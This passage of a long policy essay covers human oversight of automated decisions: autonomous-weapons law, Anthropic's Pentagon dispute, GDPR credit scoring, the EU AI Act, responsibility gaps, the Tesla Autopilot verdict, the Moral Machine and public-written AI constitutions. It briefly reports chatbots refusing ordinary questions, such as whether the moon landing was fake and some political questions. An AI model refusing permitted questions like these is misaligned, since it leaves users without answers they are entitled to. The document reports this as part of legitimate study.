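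Testing can also support human control instead of replacing it. A commander who limits a drone's search to one hour needs to know how often the drone is wrong, and he can learn this only from testing. He still has to find out about any refugees on the road, because no test could have included them.

### Existing law and verification

The United States and Russia are right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. A commander who launches a drone must comply with humanitarian law, whatever technology the drone uses. The US and countries that agree with it on this issue fear that new rules would hinder weapons that might be useful or even more precise, and India has warned against stigmatizing the technology.

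Supporters of a treaty reply that general duties leave too much open. The law requires precautions, but does not specify how long a weapon may search on its own. The US delegation itself told the preparatory meeting that the group needed more time to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when a modified weapon needs a new review. That admission weakens the claim that existing law is enough, although guidelines could also fill such gaps. States have added specific rules to general ones before, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 even though the law already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

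A limit on autonomy is harder to check than a ban on blinding lasers. Two drones may look identical, and a software setting may determine whether one needs a person's approval to attack. A government could remove the approval step soon after an inspection, and few governments would let foreign inspectors read their code. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep sealed, tamper-proof records of each attack, including the operator's command, and open them to investigators if somebody alleged a violation. These records could expose a false claim that a person had approved a strike, but states would have to agree to keep them and hand them over.

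Treaties can also work without inspections if armies expect to benefit from mutual restraint or governments care about their reputation. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines became the norm in much of the world, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave. Governments may be just as reluctant to give up autonomous drones if they expect to fight an enemy that uses them.

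### The US–China statement on nuclear weapons

Rival powers have found it easier to agree where neither wants a machine to decide. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for a careful approach to military AI. The statement created no legal obligation and no way to check compliance. Both governments gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither leader had an obvious reason to hand the decision to software.

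The statement covers the decision to launch but not the warnings that lead to it. A country could replace an officer like Stanislav Petrov with software and still comply, as long as its leader made the final choice. That leader might then have a few minutes to respond to a false alarm that no one had questioned. The 2022 American nuclear policy went further by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

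### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army can try to limit how it is used through the contract. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried this while negotiating a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. It wanted to keep safeguards against using its models in autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans, but the Pentagon rejected any limits imposed by a private contractor, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

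Anthropic argues that AI models are not reliable enough to be used safely in autonomous weapons. Like Arkin's support for a moratorium, this is an objection to present technology rather than to machines killing people in principle. The Pentagon argues that private companies should not constrain military action. It has a good reason in a democracy, where voters can replace a government but not a company's management. But the company that built a model may know more about its failures than the officers who use it. A supplier can also refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe, and the government can then buy from another supplier.

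In March 2026 the government also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), one was a procurement law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, and the government had never publicly used it against an American company. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

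In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against it in August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and treated it as retaliation against a critic of the government. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But it found that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent uses the department considered authorized.

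The Washington judges saw no contradiction between the two rulings, because the laws differ and the one they applied does not require a bad motive. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. By that reasoning, almost any supplier that can update its AI could pose a risk if it also insisted on limits.

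The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for department work. Other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

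Neither court had to decide how much human control an autonomous weapon needs. If the Pentagon buys models from companies that impose no such limit, the main American rule specific to these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can change.

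## Legal duties of human oversight, and who is blamed when it fails

Armed forces mostly write their own rules on human control, while banks, employers and public agencies must follow legislation. Two European Union laws give people a part in automated decisions. One grants rights to the person the decision is about, and the other regulates how companies design and use the system.

### When a score is itself the decision

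Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

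The word "solely" leaves a way around the rule, because a bank could have an officer sign whatever its program recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a rough explanation of how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

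The Court disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically and, according to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency makes an automated decision by producing it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score to OQ, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

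Automated scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision making applies credit scoring*.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could be a decision at a bank that follows it and only information at one that weighs it against other evidence. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank makes no difference if staff follow the score almost every time.

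But people may also agree with a machine because it is usually right. If 99 per cent of a program's recommendations are correct, a perfect reviewer accepts only one per cent fewer of them than a reviewer who accepts everything without opening a file. A bank would therefore need better evidence than how often its officer agrees with the program to prove that she really decides, such as how many errors planted to test her she catches.

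### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess whether people are creditworthy. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
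- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A loan program can stop safely at any time because its letters can be sent later, but a surgical robot might do harm by stopping in the middle of an incision. Its designer therefore also has to work out how it can stop safely.

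For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The second check may therefore be missing in cases where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

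The bank that uses the program has to assign people to oversee it. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, summarizes the arrangement as "Provider builds it, deployer staffs it". *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn the officer about the bias, but the bank decides whether she reviews 20 files a day or 300.

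Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A reviewer who has every ability it lists may still add more errors than she corrects.

These duties do not apply yet, although Article 22 of the GDPR already does. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties for the first group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This group includes credit scoring. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows on 2 August 2028, and certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

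### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasized that officials must keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining what counts as meaningful.

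Green's first objection is that these policies assume an ability that people mostly lack. Besides the experiments on automation bias, he cites evidence from police and courts. London officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges relied too little on programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, often overriding recommendations to release people. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green also finds the task itself contradictory, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

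His second objection is that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score unless it can change some sentences, and if it can, its accuracy matters. He thinks the court should have examined the program more closely instead of relying on the judge to make up for its faults.

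Green adds that even perfect oversight would not justify every system. A reviewer who caught every false match would make police facial recognition more accurate, but the objection to mass surveillance would be just as strong.

The evidence supports Green's first objection when the reviewer sees only what the program saw. The objection is weaker when the reviewer knows more, as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did, an exception that Green acknowledges. His second objection does not depend on how well people perform on average. Many of the fraud findings that Michigan's reviewers had taken part in were wrong, yet the state agreed to involve a person in every determination, which was easier to promise than a program that worked.

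### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues say legislators arrive at such rules through the "MABA-MABA trap", named after a nickname for lists like Fitts's, "men are better at, machines are better at". A legislator notices that algorithms are inflexible and people are flexible, and so adds a person without asking whether anyone could be flexible in that position. The resulting system may combine a slow human with a rigid machine.

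They propose specifying what the person is for, since otherwise nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. Each of their nine roles would need a different test. If the loan officer is there to correct errors, the bank can plant some and see whether she catches them. If she is there for resilience, so that lending continues when the program fails, the bank can switch the program off for a day and see whether she copes. If she is there to treat applicants with dignity, a hearing may succeed even if it changes no decisions. Counting errors would not measure success in their "warm body" role, which exists to preserve a human job.

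Crootof and colleagues want the law to regulate the whole system, including its screens, its training and the organization around it, as American regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors. They present the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example to avoid.

Green's criticism applies least to the role of hearing appeals. Suppose a program refuses an applicant because she missed three payments, but her file doesn't show that she was in hospital at the time. An officer who listens to her learns this, so the officer doesn't have to be better than the program at reading the file.

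Appeals also make it easier for a reviewer to reduce errors, because people who know that a refusal is mistaken have more reason to appeal. If 25 per cent of the appeals concern mistakes, a reviewer reduces the number of errors as long as she is more than three times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. If only 5 per cent of the refusals she reviews are wrong, she must be more than 19 times as likely.

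There is also a moral argument for a human judge, described in a Jotwell review of work by the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson. The argument is that a person who dispenses justice should be subject to the same laws as the person she judges. A program does not meet this condition, because it will never need a loan or stand trial. Green also accepts that decisions involving ethical and contextual judgement need a human.

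However, Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to appeal, and that the harm may be done before anyone reviews the case. Some of the people in Michigan never saw the questionnaire that would have let them defend themselves. A law that relies on appeals must ensure that people at least learn about the decision and the reasons for it.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

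A reviewer can also give the law someone to hold responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control its behaviour. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what a learning machine will do after months of use, so there may be no one we can fairly blame.

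In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned that it could choose badly. The commander did not control the choice, although commanders already answer for some of their soldiers' crimes. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

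The gap is narrower than this suggests. A bank whose program wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty cannot foresee which applicants will be wrongly refused, but it can foresee that some will be. It can fairly be held responsible for choosing to use the program anyway. The law can also require companies to pay for certain harms without proof that they were at fault. This compensates victims even when nobody deserves blame, which closes the financial part of the gap but not the moral part that concerned Matthias and Sparrow.

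Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite failure, the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers.

Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the American destroyer *John S. McCain* and another vessel, in which ten sailors died. The destroyer's new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations without realizing it. The display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its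 destroyers.

After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing initially blamed the pilots. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight-control software. They also found that Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about it, so the training materials lacked information the pilots needed.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the three companies behind the technology also blamed its users. The investigators did make a serious mistake, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

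A law that solves one of these problems can cause the other. A rule that names a person as responsible for each decision closes the responsibility gap, but it creates a moral crumple zone if that person has no time, information or authority.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between a driver and the maker of his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

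In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), which left 67 per cent for McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

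Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 9 November). The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence to find that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

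The jury blamed McGee for looking away and Tesla for its part in the danger, so the case does not fit the responsibility gap. McGee was not simply a moral crumple zone either, because he could have kept his eyes on the road or slowed down before reaching for the phone, whereas a gunner with half a second to override a machine can do almost nothing. But if Tesla gave him a false idea of what Autopilot could handle, he could not easily judge when he had to watch the road. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged Uber's test driver but not the company.

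The jury's percentages do not measure control, and another jury might have chosen different ones. An appeals court could still overturn the verdict.

### Matching blame to control

In the Tesla appeal, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues that makers who must pay for the harm their systems cause have a reason to improve every car they sell, which no driver can do (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). Makers' influence on how drivers behave weakens this objection. A maker decides how it advertises the system, whether a camera checks that the driver is watching, and what the car does if he isn't. Full liability for the maker makes most sense at SAE level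 3 and above, where the driver is allowed to stop watching.

At level 2, dividing the fault gives both sides a reason to be careful, but it is slow. The courts had not finished with the Key Largo case more than seven years after the crash. Victims may also not receive the full amount, because few drivers could pay 67 per cent of $130 million, about $87 million. Some legal systems let a victim collect the full amount from any party at fault, who then has to recover the others' shares. This protects the victim, but a company that was one-third responsible may end up paying the full amount.

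Either approach needs records of who could have intervened. For a car, investigators need to know when it detected the hazard, when it warned the driver, and how long he had to respond. Recording who was in control at the moment of impact isn't enough, since Autopilot has sometimes switched off less than a second earlier. For a loan, the log should record what the officer saw and how much time she had, which would be an average of 12 seconds per file if she approved 300 in an hour.

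A log that records only a bank officer's clicks could make the crumple zone worse, because the bank could use it to prove that she approved the mistake. Records of earlier decisions made higher up in the organization are just as important. Boeing considered and rejected a warning light that would have told pilots when the flight-control software failed to activate. In a bank, a comparable record might be a memo showing that managers knew the program's error rate when they set the officer's quota.

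The people who oversee a system also need a way to keep it out of use. Article 14 lets an overseer decline to use a system in a particular situation, but it doesn't let her stop her employer from deploying it. Green would give that power to institutions. A public agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show in experiments that its staff can oversee it. It would then need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. If Detroit had required this, council members could have asked about the 96 per cent error rate before anyone was arrested.

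Testing and approval delay a new system, which is harmful if it is better than the old one. If a program would prevent 100 wrong benefit decisions a month, 600 more people would receive wrong decisions during a six-month review. Green accepts this burden for high-stakes uses, and his proposal would apply only above a certain threshold. The proposal would also change who has to answer for a failure. An agency head who signed a report saying that staff could catch the program's errors would find it harder to blame the clerk who missed one.

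## How public values are turned into rules for machines

A city council can approve or reject a surveillance program with a single vote, but a driverless car needs more detailed instructions, such as how much extra risk its passengers should bear to protect a pedestrian. To base such instructions on public values, somebody has to choose whom to ask, find out what they think, combine their answers, program the result into the machine and test how it behaves. Rahwan's proposed social contract depends on all five steps, and the organizers' choices at each step can change the outcome.

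### The social dilemma of driverless cars

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

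Participants were less keen to ride in a car that would sacrifice its passengers. When they imagined travelling with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that would always protect its passengers.

This is a social dilemma, because each person would be safest in a car that protects its own passengers while all other cars would sacrifice theirs to save more people. If everyone buys the protective car, more people die than if everyone buys the other kind. Governments often solve such problems by making the rule compulsory, but most participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

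Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law meant to save lives could cause more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule of self-sacrifice would prevent 5 more. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would need about 200 years to save as many lives as the delay lost.

The surveys measured what people said in 2015 about cars they could not yet buy, and the researchers did not expect these attitudes to be permanent. Robotaxis also make the company's choice of program matter more than the buyer's, because a passenger can decide whether to ride but not how the car is programmed.

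### The Moral Machine

Rahwan and others then asked far more people about many more situations. Their website, the Moral Machine, opened in 2016 and showed a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes, each fatal to a different group. For example, the car could kill three elderly people crossing against a signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. Each session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of which came from a pool of about 26 million. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally.

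*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Participants most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing the young was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing the old, so participants chose the young about three times out of four. They also tended to spare women, athletic people, people of high status and those who obeyed the traffic signal. They had only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

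Players' age, sex, income, education, politics and religion did not reverse any of these preferences, but their countries differed in how strongly they held them. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters:

- Western, including North America and much of Europe. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, people here were more likely to have a strong preference for saving the larger group.
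- Eastern, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for the young over the old was much weaker.
- Southern, including Latin America and France. Players favoured the young, women and athletic people more strongly, and people over pets less strongly.

Players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally. Players in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters. These correlations across countries do not show what caused the differences.

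Later surveys do not always match this map. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports that Japanese respondents favoured pedestrians much more strongly than British ones did, and calls this consistent with the Moral Machine. But Awad and colleagues found that the preference for pedestrians was one of only two that were about equally strong in all three clusters.

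### From answers to a voting rule

A car that is about to crash has no time to poll anyone. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, worked out how it could consult a model of the voters instead. They used about 18 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
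2. Learn a set of weights for each voter, one for each of 23 features, such as the number of children or whether the victims are passengers.
3. Average the weights of all voters.
4. In an emergency, score each available outcome with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

The second step assumes that people are not perfectly consistent. If *β* is a voter's list of weights and *A* and *B* describe two outcomes, the probability that the voter prefers *A* is

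Φ(*β* · (*A* − *B*))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 between the two scores gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent. The program looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

Averaging makes the fourth step fast, but it can change which option wins. For example, three voters might differ only in the weight they give to saving a passenger rather than a pedestrian: 1, 1 and −3. The first two choose the passenger 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never does, so the passenger gets an average of 56 per cent of the votes. But the average weight is −1/3, so the car saves the pedestrian. The method gives the third voter more influence because that voter's answers were more consistent.

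Such reversals seem to be rare. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated election among the individual models. The two methods produced the same winner in 98.2 per cent of tests with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent of tests with ten. This comparison tests only the averaging step. Nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted in those cases, and the program had only about 14 answers from each of them. In a simulation with simpler choices, even 30 answers per voter led to the right winner only 84.3 per cent of the time.

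Averaging also does little for people who are regularly outvoted. If 60 per cent of voters always favour passengers and 40 per cent always favour pedestrians, the car will favour passengers in every case, not in 60 per cent of them. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) treats this as a fundamental limitation of averaging.

### When majorities contradict each other

A different problem can arise even when everybody's preferences are clear and count equally. Suppose a regulator wants to choose between three policies for driverless cars: passenger priority (P), equal weight (E) and pedestrian priority (W). Three groups of equal size rank them as follows:

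| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | E | W |
| 2 | E | W | P |
| 3 | W | P | E |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer P to E, groups 1 and 2 prefer E to W, and groups 2 and 3 prefer W to P. Whichever option the regulator chooses, two-thirds of the public would prefer another.

The regulator could hold two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining policy, but the outcome would then depend on which two policies are compared first. If P faces E first, P wins and then loses to W. If E faces W first, E wins and then loses to P. The official who writes the agenda can therefore get any of the three policies approved by a majority.

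Assigning points does not help here, because if each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, every policy gets three. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it does not simply copy one person's ranking. Noothigattu's method always produces a ranking, but it does this by using the strength of the learned weights, which is how the third voter in the earlier example could outweigh the other two.

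A circle of majorities may be unusual in practice. Equal weight is a compromise between the other two policies, so it is odd that group 3 likes it least. If group 3 ranked the policies W-E-P instead, E would beat both of the others. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities cannot form a circle if the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. Surveys should ask people to rank whole policies, since a question about only two cannot show whether a third would do better.

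### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a rule that doesn't require a vote. As Rahwan describes it, a self-driving car should do what rational people would choose if they did not know whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. This "veil of ignorance" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. Leben concludes that such people would choose the action whose worst outcome for any individual is least bad, a rule called maximin.

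Suppose a car can swerve, which gives its only passenger a 30 per cent risk of death, or stay in its lane, which gives each of five pedestrians a 20 per cent risk. Under the maximin rule, the car should stay, because nobody then faces a risk above 20 per cent. But staying would cause an average of one death, compared with 0.3 for swerving.

The economist John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that people behind the veil would consider their average chances instead. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people has a 5 per cent chance of dying if the car swerves and about 17 per cent if it stays, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours swerving. This matches the preference of the Moral Machine's players for saving more people.

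Leben's rule and Harsanyi's both ignore whether a victim is rich, athletic or female, which protects people from popular prejudice. But a public decision is still needed, because somebody has to choose between the two rules.

### Asking people who know the problem

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, decides which of several hundred organizations, such as food pantries, receives each food donation. In a project called WeBuildAI, the computer scientist Min Kyung Lee worked with Noothigattu, his co-author Ariel Procaccia and others to build a model of the people involved that would make this decision.

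According to Noothigattu and colleagues, the voters were a few dozen donors, recipient organizations, volunteers and employees. Many compared up to 100 pairs of possible recipients, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time. The software ranks the organizations for each donation and a dispatcher makes the final choice, so the system has both a person and a small society in the loop.

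These voters knew the work and would live with the result. Unlike the players of the Moral Machine, they also faced choices that the charity makes. But the method needs a community small enough to identify. The people who eat the food had a say only through the organizations that serve them.

### A constitution for a language model

Language models have many users and meet more situations than anyone can list. Anthropic trains its models partly with a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model compares two of its own answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and further training makes such answers more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution more easily than the unexplained choices of paid raters, on which other training methods rely.

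In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let the public write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and proposals that a constitution could not implement, the researchers had 275 statements.

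To choose among these, they used software that sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other, and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. If 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one support a statement, it scores 0.69 and fails. A statement with 86 and 85 per cent support scores 0.73 and passes, although fewer people support it overall.

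The scoring lets a group that strongly objects keep a statement out even if it is the smaller group, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. But this protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5 per cent of participants have a disability and otherwise vote much like everyone else, they have no such veto.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and more often described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

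The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a standard test of social bias, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence for the landing, while the other model refused to answer. However, the public's model refused to answer political questions more often.

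These differences are consistent with the constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether a model obeyed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow any particular principle. The process also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public may ask for both honesty and kindness without saying which should take priority when the truth would hurt someone. Rahwan wanted society to settle trade-offs of this kind.

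In 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

### Rankings and deliberation

OpenAI started from the Model Spec, a document written by its own staff that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choice. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

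People agreed with the AI model's ranking about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of answers, two unrelated rankings would agree half the time by chance. OpenAI also acknowledges that it trained the ranking model on human preference data, which could make it agree with people regardless of what is in the Model Spec.

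A researcher and an AI system separately proposed changes to the document that would reduce the disagreements. For example, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the AI system missed this. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

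Both projects mostly recorded opinions that people already had. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system that helps people revise their opinions, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups in Britain wrote their views on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the winning draft, collected criticism and wrote a revised version.

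Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. The experiment did not change the rules of any AI system, but the same procedure could help a public draft a constitution. Using it this way would give the AI system that writes the drafts a lot of influence over the wording. The system in the experiment also did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a shared mistake.

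### Unrepresentative samples and artificial dilemmas

The Moral Machine's players were volunteers, so even 40 million answers may not represent the wider public. The countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 players, so a worldwide average largely reflects the countries where the site was popular. Awad and colleagues argue that the regional differences match what other research has found about these cultures, which would be unlikely if the answers were meaningless. They still advise governments not to treat the data as conclusive, and they hope for more inclusive consultations.

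Smaller projects can control who takes part, but they leave people out. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third of them lived in the United States. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. This made the answers more useful, but it also made the sample less representative.

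Critics also object that real cars do not face the Moral Machine's choices. Its players knew exactly who would die, whereas the software in Uber's test car never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. A car that cannot reliably tell a pedestrian from a bicycle cannot apply a rule that distinguishes doctors from athletes. The format also forces players to choose between two groups. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people preferred that the car stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this led to the best result.

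The Moral Machine's players generally spared the larger number of people, and so did participants in a somewhat more realistic experiment. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put participants at the wheel of a car in virtual reality and made them choose between two lanes.

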